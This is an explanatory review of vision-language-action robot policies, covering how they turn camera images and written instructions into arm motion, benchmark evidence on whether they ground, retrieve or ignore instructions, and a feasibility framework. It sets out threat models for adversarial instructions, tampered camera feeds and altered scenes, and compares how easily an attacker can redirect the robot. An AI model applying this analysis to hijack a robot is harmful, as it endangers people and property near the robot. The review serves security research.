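# Vision-language-action robot policies and the feasibility of adversarial instructions in a scene

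## Robot policies that turn images and instructions into motion

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and returns motion commands for a robot. For example, given a picture of a table and the instruction "put the bowl on the plate", the network returns commands that move the robot's arm. Roboticists call anything that maps a robot's inputs to its next actions a "policy", and VLA policies are the kind that grew out of large language models.

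The term "vision-language-action" dates from July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a model with billions of parameters that took text and images as input and produced robot actions directly. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* describes a demonstration in which researchers put a can of Coca-Cola on a counter with framed photographs of celebrities and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. The robot did so even though she appeared nowhere in the robot training data, because the model had learned to recognize her from the web. Earlier robots used separately engineered modules for perception, planning and control. *SoK*, a review of robot security by Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), reports that those systems performed well on well-defined tasks in controlled surroundings.

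Plain-language instructions now control robots that can break things, and people other than the owner may be able to write those instructions or alter what the camera records. What they can make the robot do depends on the scene (the objects, their positions and the robot's starting state) and on what the policy has learned to do.

### The control cycle

Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, write a VLA policy as a function of two arguments:

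Π(τ, o) = (a₁, a₂, …, a_H)

Here τ is the instruction, o is the observation, and a₁ to a_H are a short sequence of motor commands, called an action chunk. The observation consists of one or more colour images and, in some systems, readings of the robot's joints and gripper, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* by Li, Yin and colleagues (2026). One control cycle goes as follows.

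1. The cameras record the current observation.
2. The control software passes that observation and the instruction to the policy, which returns H actions.
3. The robot executes the first m of them, where m is at most H, and drops the rest.
4. The cameras record again, and the software queries the policy again with the new observation and the same instruction.

In symbols, if s_k is the physical state at cycle k, g turns a state into an observation, and F stands for the physics of the robot and the table, then

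s_{k+1} = F(s_k, first m actions of Π(τ, g(s_k))).

A rollout is a complete run from the first action to the end of the episode. In the formula, the state has a step number but the instruction does not, because the instruction stays the same throughout the rollout. To put a bowl on a plate, for example, the arm has to reach, grasp, lift, carry, align and release. The policy receives the same instruction in all six phases, so it must use the image to determine which phase comes next.

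A change in the wording can therefore alter the robot's action at every query, and each altered action changes the images that follow. After a slightly different reach, for example, the gripper may hide part of the bowl that it would otherwise have left in view. Puthumanaillam and colleagues conclude that experimenters have to run the robot to judge an altered instruction, because they cannot judge it from its effect on one stored image.

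### From a language model to motor commands

Developers usually start with a vision-language model, a network already trained on web images and text to produce words about pictures, and train it further on robot demonstrations. In a typical demonstration, a person steers the arm through a task by remote control while software records the images and commands. Each recording comes with a sentence describing the task. The training method, behaviour cloning, adjusts the network to make the demonstrator's actions as probable as possible given the images and the sentence. It does this by minimising −Σ log π(a_t | o₁…o_t, τ), averaged over the demonstrations, where π is the policy, a_t is the action at time t, o₁…o_t are the images up to that time, and τ is the sentence.

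One example is OpenVLA, an openly available policy with 7 billion parameters. Its visual encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, and a small projector converts these into the format a language model uses for words. The language model, Llama 2, then processes the image and the instruction as a single sequence (*OpenVLA*, 2024). The developers trained the policy on 970,000 demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of recordings from 22 kinds of robot.

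OpenVLA represents robot movements as discrete action tokens so that a language model, which normally emits words or pieces of words, can produce them. Each movement consists of seven numbers, which describe a small change in the gripper's position and orientation and whether it opens or closes. According to *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025), the developers took the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training values for each number and divided it into 256 equal bins. If that range ran from −1 to 1, each bin would be just under 0.008 wide. The bins replaced the 256 least-used tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary, so the model emits a movement one token at a time, as it would a phrase. This slows the model down because each additional number requires another token.

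Other policies attach a separate output module, an action head, that produces continuous values. The simplest version computes them in one pass. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) introduced OpenVLA-OFT, a revision of OpenVLA that replaces the language model's output layer with a small network that works this way. Diffusion and flow-matching heads instead start from random numbers and transform them, over several steps, into actions that suit the image and the instruction. This helps because demonstrators do the same task differently. If half of them carried a bowl to the left of a wine bottle and half to the right, a head that predicts one best value might average the two routes and hit the bottle, while a diffusion head can produce either route. Flow matching usually needs fewer steps than standard diffusion, which helps when the robot has to react quickly.

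The output type also matters for attacks. Methods for forcing a chatbot to emit a chosen string carry over readily to OpenVLA, which outputs movements as strings, but a flow head produces no string to target. An attack scored only on the final physical result depends less on the decoder, and Puthumanaillam and colleagues tested one on nine policies covering both output types.

### The models in use in late 2026

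OpenVLA (2024) remains a common starting point, and *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) notes that many later systems build on it. It is large compared with most current policies, which use a vision-language model of 2 to 4 billion parameters, according to *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026).

In 2025, the start-up Physical Intelligence released π0.5 (read "pi-zero-point-five"), a model with a flow-matching head and weights that anyone can download. Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots* describes it as widely used, though no longer the company's most advanced model. The newer models are harder to access. The company announced on 13 October, in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), that customers could fine-tune its latest models and run them through a hosted service. The announcement does not name the latest model, but MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence*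 (2026) mentions a π0.7.

GR00T is the chip maker NVIDIA's line of robot models. Puthumanaillam and colleagues attacked GR00T N1, but NVIDIA introduced GR00T 2 on 9 November 2026 and listed it among its open models again in a press release of 1 December. Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026) reports that the company promised the weights for that month. GR00T 2 is a "world action model", which predicts the next seconds of video together with the movements that would bring them about, whereas an ordinary VLA policy predicts only movements. It still takes recent camera frames, a text instruction and the state of the robot as inputs, so an attacker could still try to manipulate it through the instruction. However, attack results for GR00T N1 may not hold for GR00T 2.

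### Robots with a planner on top

All these models can work end to end, with a single network turning instructions into motion. Many robots add a planner, a language model that writes steps, code or sub-instructions for a separate controller or policy to carry out. Gong and colleagues describe this arrangement as two functions. The planner computes a plan p = G(u, o) from the user's request u and the observation o, and the policy computes an action a = Π(o, p). The policy therefore receives the plan instead of the user's words. If the user asks the robot to tidy the table, the planner might first send "put the bowl on the plate" and then "put the wine bottle on the rack", and the policy would treat each as its instruction.

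Pairing a robot policy with a separate reasoning model can improve results considerably. *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026) reports tests in which a reasoning model split the job into stages and checked progress while GR00T 2 moved the arms. Together they assembled a toy aeroplane, a tractor and a car from scattered parts in 98, 97 and 97 of 100 attempts, respectively. Without the reasoning model, GR00T 2 succeeded in between 71 and 84. Planning takes time, however. Infobae mentions an average wait of more than seven seconds between decisions in a waste-sorting task, compared with 124 milliseconds for one prediction by the smaller GR00T 2 Turbo.

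General-purpose models have begun to control robots themselves. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on the robot benchmark RoboLab-120, taking 18.56 seconds per query, during which the scene can change.

A planner is one more component that an attacker must get past. It may refuse a request, reword it or pass it on. Even a harmful plan has no effect unless the robot can carry out its steps.

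### Simulated benchmarks and the success predicate

Simulation lets researchers reset a scene exactly and run it hundreds of times, and most of the measurements in this field come from a few shared benchmarks. The one that matters most here is LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations for each. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, built it to study how robots retain old skills while they learn new ones, and VLA researchers have since adopted it as a general test. They mostly use four suites of ten tasks:

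- LIBERO-Spatial varies where the bowl stands.
- LIBERO-Object varies the object to pick up.
- LIBERO-Goal varies the task and keeps the objects and layout fixed.
- LIBERO-Long consists of longer, multi-step jobs.

*GIFT* (2026) follows the now-common protocol of 50 rollouts per instruction, or 500 per suite. With 50 rollouts, the score for a single instruction is rough. If a policy's true success rate is 80%, the standard error is nearly 6 percentage points.

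SimplerEnv simulates common real robot set-ups, and *Chain of World* (2026) describes its results as strongly correlated with performance on the real robots. CALVIN places a simulated arm at a desk and tests, among other things, whether it can carry out several language instructions in a row.

In LIBERO a computer decides whether the robot has succeeded. Liu and colleagues attach to each task a success predicate, a true-or-false test on the physical state, which they write as g: S → {0, 1}. They assemble it from small statements such as Open(X), On(A, B) and In(A, B). For the instruction to open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl inside, the predicate is

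Open(top drawer) ∧ In(bowl, top drawer)

and the simulation stops as soon as both parts hold. The test covers what it names and nothing else. A robot that knocks over the wine bottle on its way to the drawer still passes.

### One table, ten tasks

The LIBERO-Goal suite supplies the example that the rest of this account keeps coming back to. On a simulated table stand a bowl, a plate, a stove, a cabinet with drawers, a wine bottle, a rack and a packet of cream cheese. The suite defines ten tasks for this one arrangement, which *Commit While Futures Agree* (2026) lists in full and which sort by the object that the robot must act on:

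| Object | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Bowl | onto the stove; onto the plate; on top of the cabinet; into the top drawer, which the robot must first open |
| Wine bottle | on top of the cabinet; onto the rack |
| Cream cheese | into the bowl |
| Plate | push it to the front of the stove |
| Stove | switch it on |
| Middle drawer | open it |

The opening image doesn't show which of the ten tasks the user wants, so the policy has to use the instruction. A policy that ignored the instruction and always performed the same task would score 10%. Three of the bowl tasks can begin with the same reach and grasp, and differ only after the robot lifts the bowl.

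The objects on the table also limit which instructions are feasible. LIBERO-Long includes an instruction to put a mug in the microwave, but this table has neither.

### Kinds of attack, and who could mount them

A targeted attack succeeds only if the robot brings about an outcome that the attacker chose. Puthumanaillam and colleagues count a success only if the final state meets the attacker's goal condition and fails the user's. For example, if the user wants the bowl on the stove and the attacker wants it on the plate, the bowl must end up on the plate. An untargeted attack succeeds if the robot fails, slows down or breaks a constraint in any way, so the bowl may land on the floor or the arm may never move. Some papers also call an attack "targeted" when it makes the policy output a particular low-level movement. This achieves much less than a chosen outcome, because putting a bowl on a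 plate takes a sequence of movements.

The user has the easiest access to the instruction and may be the attacker. The attacker could also be someone who has broken into the software between the user and the policy. Gong and colleagues point to compromised cloud services that manipulate the information a robot's model receives. Hosted models increase this risk because each query travels over a network.

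An attacker who controls the image can tamper with the camera feed or place a printed patch in view. Both methods change the pixels but leave the robot's physical options largely unchanged. Changing the scene takes less skill, since anyone who can reach the table can remove the plate or add a second bowl. This changes both the image and the set of tasks the robot could complete. Li and colleagues add two more points of attack, the robot's readings of its own joints and the demonstrations used to train the policy.

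Attackers also differ in how much they know. Gong and colleagues grade access to the system as none, black-box, grey-box or white-box. Puthumanaillam and colleagues let the attacker change only the text, once, before the episode begins, but the attacker may first try many wordings on the same policy in the same task environment. The researchers concede that this may overestimate what an attacker could do against a locked-down robot. Open weights make such trials more realistic, because anybody can test attacks on a downloaded copy of π0.5, although a company that has fine-tuned the model on its own data will be running something slightly different.

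## How an instruction selects a behaviour in a scene

Grounding means connecting the words of an instruction to objects, places and relations in the scene. To ground "put the bowl on the plate", a policy has to find the bowl and the plate in the current image and direct the arm to them. If somebody slides the bowl 20 centimetres to the left before the episode starts, the gripper should close 20 centimetres further left.

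A robot can also put the bowl on the plate without grounding any of the instruction's words in the scene. The policy may have learned to associate that instruction with a certain movement, or to make a certain movement whenever it sees a similar table, whatever the instruction.

### Grounding, retrieving and ignoring

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, contrast grounding with retrieval in two formulas. With o for the observation, τ for the instruction and a for the action, as before, a grounded policy has the form

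π(a | o, τ) = π(a | find(o, r(τ))).

Here r(τ) is what the words refer to, and "find" locates it in the current image. A policy that retrieves has the form

π(a | o, τ) = π(a | k(τ)), where k(τ) is the j that minimises d(f(τ), f(τ_j)).

The τ_j are the training instructions, f turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and d measures the distance between two such lists. The policy picks the training instruction closest to the new one and performs the movement paired with it. The formula no longer includes the image. This is an idealisation, as Chen and colleagues say, because real policies still use the image to steer while they carry out the retrieved movement.

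If a policy ignores the instruction τ, the image o alone determines the movement a, so π(a | o, τ) ≈ p(a | o). Researchers call this a vision shortcut.

In a familiar scene with a familiar instruction, all three kinds of policy move the arm in the same way, so a high LIBERO score does not show which kind a policy is. To find out, researchers have to change the scene or the instruction and watch where the arm goes.

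| Change | Grounding | Retrieval | Ignoring the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a different object in the same scene | Goes to that object | Goes to where that object stood in training | Repeats the scene's usual task |
| Move the named object and keep the sentence | Goes to the new place | Goes to the old place | Goes to the old place |
| Replace the sentence with nonsense | Has no target | Has no clear match | Repeats the scene's usual task |

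Moving the object reveals a lack of grounding, but it cannot show whether the policy used the instruction to retrieve a learned motion or ignored the instruction, since the arm goes to the object's old place in both cases. Several published demonstrations have this weakness.

### Evidence that policies ignore the sentence

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) took a policy trained to "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" and replaced the instruction with a meaningless string of letters. The arm still made nearly the same movement and grasped the salad dressing. When they removed the bottle and kept the proper instruction, the arm reached for the empty spot. When they put a can of alphabet soup there, it took the soup.

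Of the three tests, only the nonsense test is specific evidence that the policy ignores the instruction, because a policy that retrieved the salad-dressing movement would also reach for an empty spot. Zhou and colleagues use all three to illustrate a single task and report no rates.

Their benchmark, also called LIBERO-PRO, had a fault as well. Chen and colleagues found that the released code took the instruction from the task file's name instead of reading the altered one stored inside the file. In the tests with reworded instructions and changed tasks, the policies therefore received the original sentence while the success predicate scored the new task. The maintainers have acknowledged the fault. Zhou and colleagues do not say whether the nonsense test used the same code.

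Stronger evidence comes from measuring how well a policy does without an instruction. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained one model normally and another with the instructions hidden. On 24 tabletop tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated household benchmark, the normally trained model succeeded in 47.8% of trials and the vision-only model in 44.6%. Each model had 50 trials per task, or 1,200 in total, so the difference is only about one and a half standard errors.

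The averages are similar, but results on individual tasks differ widely. The vision-only model did better at putting a bottle in a cabinet (70% against 46%) and much worse at moving an object from a plate to a bowl (26% against 60%). The experiment shows that a model can learn most of these tasks without language, but not whether the model that received instructions was using them.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested that more directly in *When Vision Overrides Language*. They took policies trained with instructions and withheld the instructions at test time. The table compares their success rates on LIBERO with those Lian and colleagues obtained on the same suites, with scores for normal instructions in brackets.

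| Model | Instructions withheld | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | At test time | 83.2% (97.6%) | 98.2% (98.4%) | 85.0% (94.5%) | 10.0% (97.9%) |
| π0 | At test time | 28.0% (96.8%) | 26.8% (98.8%) | 15.6% (85.2%) | 3.4% (95.8%) |
| π0.5 | At test time | 68.2% (98.8%) | 56.6% (98.2%) | 71.6% (92.4%) | 10.2% (98.0%) |
| Lian and colleagues' model | In training and at test time | 90.2% (97.8%) | 99.6% (98.8%) | 86.0% (92.0%) | 9.8% (97.4%) |

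OpenVLA-OFT hardly needs the instruction to pick up the right object in LIBERO-Object. In LIBERO-Goal, three of the four models fall to about 10% success when the instruction is empty, the score of a policy that always performs the same task. π0, the predecessor of π0.5, loses most of its ability in every suite, so it evidently relies on the instruction, though an empty instruction is also an unfamiliar input and may disrupt the policy in other ways.

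Lian and colleagues explain the pattern with an inequality from information theory:

I(τ; a | o) ≤ H(τ | o).

The left side measures how much knowing the instruction reduces uncertainty about the action once the image is known. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. If every scene in the training data comes with one task, the right side is close to zero, and the model can predict the action about as well without the instruction. In LIBERO-Goal, the image is consistent with ten equally common tasks, so the uncertainty is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

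### Taking away the familiar object

Fang and colleagues also gave policies new instructions in old scenes. Their benchmark, LIBERO-CF, pairs LIBERO's layouts with other tasks that the scene permits, such as picking up an object that was only background in training. Their "grounding rate" is how often the gripper touches the named object, whether or not the robot finishes the task. This measure is looser than the definition of grounding above, because a retrieved movement can also end at the right object.

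Across LIBERO-CF, OpenVLA-OFT touched the object named in the instruction in 4.7% of episodes, π0 in 28.8% and π0.5 in 30.8%. They completed the new task in 0.4%, 9.6% and 13.2% of episodes, respectively. They often performed the scene's original training task instead, which OpenVLA-OFT completed in 78.6% of episodes, π0 in 45.0% and π0.5 in 60.9%.

To test whether the familiar object was drawing the arm away, Fang and colleagues removed it from the 15 tasks of the spatial suite and kept the new instructions unchanged.

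| Model | Touches the named object, before → after removal | Completes the new task, before → after removal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8% → 31.9% | 1.1% → 14.4% |
| π0 | 70.9% → 92.7% | 34.4% → 51.1% |
| π0.5 | 39.3% → 68.5% | 24.4% → 54.4% |
| Average | 39.0% → 64.4% | 20.0% → 40.0% |

The policies could evidently do more of these tasks than they had shown. Contacts may have risen partly because removing an object leaves one fewer wrong thing to touch. This is less likely to explain the higher success rates, since success requires the robot to finish the task, and π0.5 more than doubled its score.

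The problem also appears on a physical robot. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 with 20 demonstrations of one task per scene and a single demonstration of each alternative. With three identical cups on the table and most demonstrations involving the middle one, the robot went to the left cup in 20% of the trials where it was told to, and to the right cup in 30%.

### Evidence that the sentence retrieves a movement

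Chen and colleagues found many cases where a robot given a changed instruction did something other than the scene's usual task, which would not happen if policies simply ignored language. They altered instructions or scenes in 381 rollouts of π0.5, and an annotator compared each video with the original task, the requested task and the other tasks from training.

The robot continued with the original task in 200 rollouts and performed a different training task in 59. It combined pieces of several tasks in 5, did or nearly did what the change called for in 101, and made no coherent movement in 16. A second annotator independently labelled 117 of the videos and agreed with the first on 91% of them about whether the robot was repeating familiar behaviour.

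The 59 switches to another training task are the clearest evidence of retrieval, because changing the instruction should not make a policy that ignores it switch tasks. Forty-four of the switches occurred in LIBERO-Goal. When Chen and colleagues changed several parts of a Goal instruction at once, the robot performed another training task in 21 of 30 rollouts. The 200 rollouts in which the robot kept to the original task are less informative, because the original instruction may have been the closest match.

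The policy can adjust the retrieved movement to the object's position. When the researchers shifted the target object by 10 centimetres, the robot followed it in 25 of 30 rollouts. They then swapped the named object with another and shifted that other object by 10 centimetres. In all nine of these rollouts, the robot tracked and picked up the other object, so the policy was using the image to guide the grasp even though it had chosen the wrong object.

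Chen and colleagues also looked for the choice of behaviour inside the network. While π0.5 processes the image and the instruction, it stores a set of vectors, called a key-value cache, that its action head uses to compute the movement. They took 45 Goal rollouts in which an altered instruction had triggered another training task. For each rollout, they combined the starting image with each of the ten training instructions and ranked the ten resulting caches by their similarity to the cache from the altered instruction.

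Comparing the network's internal states ranked the task the robot actually performed first in 34 of the 45 mistaken choices, where chance would give four or five. Comparing only the words of the instructions ranked it first in 22, about half. The image had to stay the same for the internal comparison to work, since a control that mixed scenes ranked the performed task first in only 7 cases.

To test whether the cache causes the choice or only correlates with it, Chen and colleagues replaced the cache during live rollouts. They ran π0.5 on one LIBERO-Object task while feeding its action head the cache from another task at every query. The arm ended nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 rollouts, compared with none of 200 without the replacement. The same intervention on GR00T-N1.7, a newer version of the NVIDIA model introduced above, had this result in 121 of 200 rollouts.

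With either model, the robot never completed the substituted task, probably because the substituted cache held an outdated picture of the scene. The experiment therefore replaced image information along with the words. Chen and colleagues swapped the two separately, using recorded frames from a physical arm. Swapping only the instruction redirected the predicted movement in about three quarters of 48 pairs, and swapping only the image did so in about a fifth.

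### Two routes from the words to the arm

Retrieval could mean that the policy can no longer find the named object, or that it finds the object and goes elsewhere. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) show that both occur. They ran six policies on five LIBERO-Object tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed, which shows where the arm went even if the grasp failed.

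When researchers swapped the positions of the named object and another object, five of the six policies went almost exclusively to the named object's old position. π0.5 usually did too, but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes. To test whether the policies were ignoring the instruction or using it to retrieve a location from training, the researchers then left a scene unchanged and asked for a different object in it. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA ignored the new instruction and went to the location from the scene's original task. π0, its variant π0-FAST and, in most episodes, π0.5 used the instruction to retrieve a location, going to where the newly named object had stood in training.

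Zhang and colleagues then examined attention, the mechanism that determines how much information each word or image patch takes from the others. In π0.5, an object's name attends to the object's current position, even after someone has moved it, but this does not happen in π0 or π0-FAST. The link is already missing before those two models are fine-tuned on LIBERO, so they lost it during their earlier robot training.

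Attention maps can mislead, because a network may compute something that it never uses. Zhang and colleagues therefore blocked connections inside π0.5. The instruction can affect the movement by two routes:

- Through the image: the image patches take in information from the words, and the action head reads the patches.
- Directly: the action head reads the words without going through the image.

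The unmodified policy reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes, using a stricter count that left out grasps at another task's training place. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64.

π0.5 thus does ground the name of the object, and the direct route often overrides the result. In the original scenes, the policy reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked. Training had given it no reason to prefer either route, because both led to the same place.

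With the direct route blocked, more than two thirds of the reaches still missed the moved object, so retrieval through that route cannot be the only problem. Blocking connections also puts the network in a state that did not occur in training. These findings do not apply to π0, which reached no moved objects whichever route Zhang and colleagues blocked.

### Whether the accounts conflict

Differences between the scenes explain part of the disagreement between "vision overrides language" and "instructions retrieve trajectories". In most of LIBERO, the layout and the sentence each identify the task, so a policy can use either. In LIBERO-Goal, only the sentence identifies the task, but the objects always start in nearly the same places, so a policy can still complete the task without locating them. A policy trained on LIBERO-Goal needs to tell ten sentences apart and retrieve a remembered movement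 for each.

The results fit this explanation. Models without instructions do worst in LIBERO-Goal, and most switches to another training task also occur there. When Chen and colleagues told π0.5 to put an object in a new place in LIBERO-Spatial, it still put the object in the original place in all 30 rollouts, much as a policy that ignored the instruction would.

Differences between scenes do not explain everything, however, because Zhang and colleagues found ignoring of the instruction and retrieval in different models on the same tasks. The differences between models are consistent across studies. OpenVLA-OFT, which followed the scene in their test, also keeps most of its score without instructions and touches the fewest newly named objects. π0, which followed the sentence, loses most of its score without instructions, and in the spatial suite of LIBERO-CF it touches the named object far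 more often than the other two models.

π0.5 is harder to place. It keeps about half of its LIBERO score without any instruction, yet its attention and its switches between tasks show that words matter. Zhang and colleagues point out that the two shortcuts need not exclude each other, and π0.5 seems to be a case of both.

Researchers still disagree about how to interpret some of the failures. Fang and colleagues treat a return to the scene's original object as a sign that the policy followed vision over language. The policy could also be using the new sentence to retrieve a learned behaviour, if that sentence is closest to the old one or if the newly named object stood in the same place in training. The paper's counts do not distinguish these explanations. The difference matters because strengthening the influence of language should help a policy that ignores the sentence but may harm one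 that retrieves from it.

### Corrections that change how the policy runs

Fang and colleagues propose Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG), which runs the policy twice, with and without the instruction, and exaggerates the difference:

a_CAG = a_without + ω(a_with − a_without).

Suppose the policy would move the gripper 2 centimetres to the left without the instruction and 1 centimetre to the right with it. At ω = 1.5, a value used for π0.5, the gripper moves 2.5 centimetres to the right.

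On LIBERO-CF, this method raised the share of episodes in which π0.5 touched the named object from 30.8% to 40.5%, and its success rate from 13.2% to 16.8%. Training a separate model to supply the vision-only action raised these figures to 46.3% and 21.7%. With the separate model, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate rose less, from 0.4% to 2.1%. The method cannot give a policy a skill it lacks, as Fang and colleagues note, and it lengthens each query from 80 to about 130 milliseconds.

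Zhang and colleagues tested the version without the extra model, and performance fell, as one would expect from retrieval. π0.5's score on the original LIBERO tasks dropped from 96.7% to 87.7%. When objects were moved, it reached for the alphabet soup 5 times out of 50, down from 21, and most grasps landed on the butter, which was now in the soup's old position. Amplifying the whole instruction also amplified the direct route from the instruction to that position.

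Their own method, Pathway-Separated Guidance, treats the two routes separately. At each step, the flow-matching head of π0.5 follows a computed velocity v, which the method replaces with

v + 5v_g − v_d,

where v_g is the contribution of the route through the image and v_d that of the direct route. Zhang and colleagues measure each contribution by blocking the route and subtracting. On LIBERO-Object with moved objects, π0.5 then reached the target in 52.6% of episodes instead of 22.0% and succeeded in 40.8% instead of 16.6%. Its score on the original tasks fell only slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%.

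On LIBERO-CF, the method succeeded 18.2% of the time, about as often as CAG (17.9%). It did not help with the barbecue sauce, whose name π0.5 does not link to the right object. The researchers tuned the weights on 11 tasks using 10 of the 50 evaluation starting states, which may slightly inflate the results.

### Corrections that change the training

LangForce, the method of Lian and colleagues, trains a policy to use the instruction. During training, one network computes the action twice, once from the image alone and once from the image and the instruction. An extra training term rewards internal action representations that make the instruction easier to predict than it is from the image alone. The robot runs only the computation that includes the instruction, so the method adds no delay.

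The success rate rose from 47.8% to 52.6% on the RoboCasa tasks and from 55.2% to 66.5% on SimplerEnv. A physical arm that had to pick the named vegetable succeeded in 97 of 120 trials, up from 71. The vegetable test is the most relevant because the training demonstrations for all four vegetables came from the same scene. The simulated tests mostly measure ordinary task success, so better scores there don't necessarily mean better grounding.

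Chen and colleagues' Equivariant Counterfactual Training adds demonstrations in which the same instruction calls for a different movement, for example because the table has been mirrored from left to right. It trains on each original and its counterpart in the same update. The policy then has to locate the object, because it can't choose the right movement from the instruction alone or by repeating a memorized one.

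In a comparison with matched training, average success with exchanged objects rose from 36% to 59%. Success rose less, from 21% to 28%, when the instruction asked for a new task. On a physical arm, with 400 demonstrations for each model, success with objects in new positions rose from 3 to 35 of 40 trials.

More demonstrations of the same kind do not have this effect. With all of the original LIBERO data instead of a quarter, success with exchanged objects or new tasks was still at least 34 points lower than on familiar tasks. The added scenes also have to look different from the original ones. In an early attempt, Chen and colleagues mirrored the LIBERO-Object scenes from front to back, which left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image, and success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

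The policy learns only the distinctions the new data require. Every instruction in LIBERO-Spatial names the same black bowl, and the corrected policy still picked up the bowl when Chen and colleagues asked for something else.

### What the words can choose

For fine-tuned policies like these, an instruction mostly selects from the demonstrated behaviours. There are ten for the LIBERO-Goal table. Chen and colleagues' altered instructions for that table produced one of the ten in 99 of 120 rollouts and the requested change, or something close to it, in 15. Where training paired a scene with a single task, there may be only one behaviour to select, in which case the wording of the instruction makes no difference to which behaviour is selected.

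Policies are not completely limited to the behaviours in their fine-tuning data. In Fang and colleagues' tests on a physical arm, π0.5 picked up a cube in 50% of trials and a basketball in 60%, though neither object was in its fine-tuning data. But in four of the five failures with the cube, it reverted to familiar behaviour. For some failures, it is also unclear whether the policy lacked the right behaviour or selected the wrong one. In one LIBERO-PRO test where π0.5 succeeded in 11% of episodes, a scripted controller that read the object's name and had its true position succeeded in 90 of 100.

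## What makes an instruction feasible

A robot may fail at a task because its policy selects the wrong behaviour or because no behaviour would have worked. An instruction is feasible if the scene permits the task, the robot's body can perform it and the policy is competent at it. A policy is competent at a task if it completes the task at a useful rate when the instruction is worded in a way the policy handles well, so poor wording alone doesn't make a task infeasible.

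### Four levels

An instruction has to pass four tests, each of which assumes that it has passed the ones before.

1. Presence: the things it names are in the scene, and the robot can identify them.
2. Physical possibility: the objects allow the requested change.
3. Body: this robot's arm, gripper and controls can produce the change.
4. Competence: this policy can complete the task from this starting state.

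The way to make an infeasible instruction feasible depends on the level at which it fails. If a mug is missing, someone can bring one. If the requested change is impossible with the objects present, different objects are needed. A task beyond the arm's physical capabilities requires a different robot. If the policy lacks a skill, it needs more training or, in some cases, a better prompt.

Whether an object is present can be hard to judge from a picture. A camera cannot see into a closed drawer, and if somebody adds a second bowl to the table, "the bowl" no longer identifies one object. *Evidence-Gated Task and Motion Planning with Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a kitchen robot that checks feasibility before it plans. A vision-language model looks at the images gathered so far and returns one of three verdicts: ready to plan, need more evidence, or halt. When the model needs more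 evidence, the robot inspects places it has not yet seen, whereas a model limited to yes or no would have to guess what is in the drawer.

### Six instructions for one table

Here are six instructions for the one-armed robot at the LIBERO-Goal table, with the level at which each one fails.

| Instruction | Fails at | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Put the bowl on the plate | No level | It is one of the ten demonstrated tasks |
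| Put the mug in the microwave | Presence | The table has neither |
| Put the cabinet in the bowl | Physical possibility | The cabinet is bigger than the bowl |
| Lift the bowl with one arm and the wine bottle with the other | Body | The robot has only one arm |
| Turn the bowl upside down | Probably competence | None of the ten tasks involves turning it over |
| Put the cream cheese on top of the cabinet | Competence, for some policies and some ways of asking | The policy has practised both halves but never together |

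Anyone who knows the table and the robot can judge whether the first four instructions are feasible, but the last two require knowledge of the policy. The answer for the upturned bowl is only "probably" because the policy may have learned to turn things over from other robot data before its developers fine-tuned it on LIBERO.

### When every part is familiar

In *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, Li (2025) built 20 tasks from LIBERO that recombine parts of demonstrated tasks. For example, the ten demonstrated tasks include putting the cream cheese in the bowl and putting the bowl on top of the cabinet. A person who could do both could also put the cream cheese on top of the cabinet. In each new task, the policy had learned to reach where it must grasp and where it must release, but no demonstration connected the two.

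Li ran every task ten times, first with an ordinary instruction for the new task. In another test, he gave the policy the instruction for one trained task and switched partway through to the instruction for another. For the cream cheese, he used "cream cheese in the bowl" until the arm had the packet, then "bowl on top of the cabinet".

| Policy | Ordinary instruction | Two trained instructions in turn |
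|---|---|---|
| π0 | 9% | 69% |
| π0-FAST | 15% | 35% |
| UniVLA | 21% | 2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1% | 0% |

All four policies succeed about 95% of the time on the LIBERO tasks they were fine-tuned for.

Li also steered π0 from the inside. For each trained task he averaged the internal vectors that π0 computes for the words of the instruction, which gives T₁ for the task that supplies the grasp and T₂ for the task that supplies the release. While the robot moved, he changed the vectors h for the new instruction to

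h + (1 − 2α)(T₁ − T₂),

where α rises steadily from 0 to 1. The added term pushes the policy towards the grasping task at the start, disappears halfway and then pushes towards the releasing task. With this help π0 succeeded in 83% of runs.

Li's results support the claim that π0 has learned two movements that outside help can join. This is narrower than his conclusion that π0 has the ability to do these tasks but cannot use it unaided. His further tests show that such movements depend closely on the starting state. When he moved the target objects in LIBERO-Object away from the two spots they occupied in training, all four policies reached for the old spots and failed every time.

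Whether the cream cheese task is feasible for π0 therefore depends on whether the attacker can change the instruction during the episode. On the ten new tasks that Li based on the LIBERO-Goal table, π0 succeeds 2% of the time with one fixed sentence and 72% of the time when the instruction switches partway through. An attacker who can set the text only once, before the episode starts, is limited to the 2% success rate.

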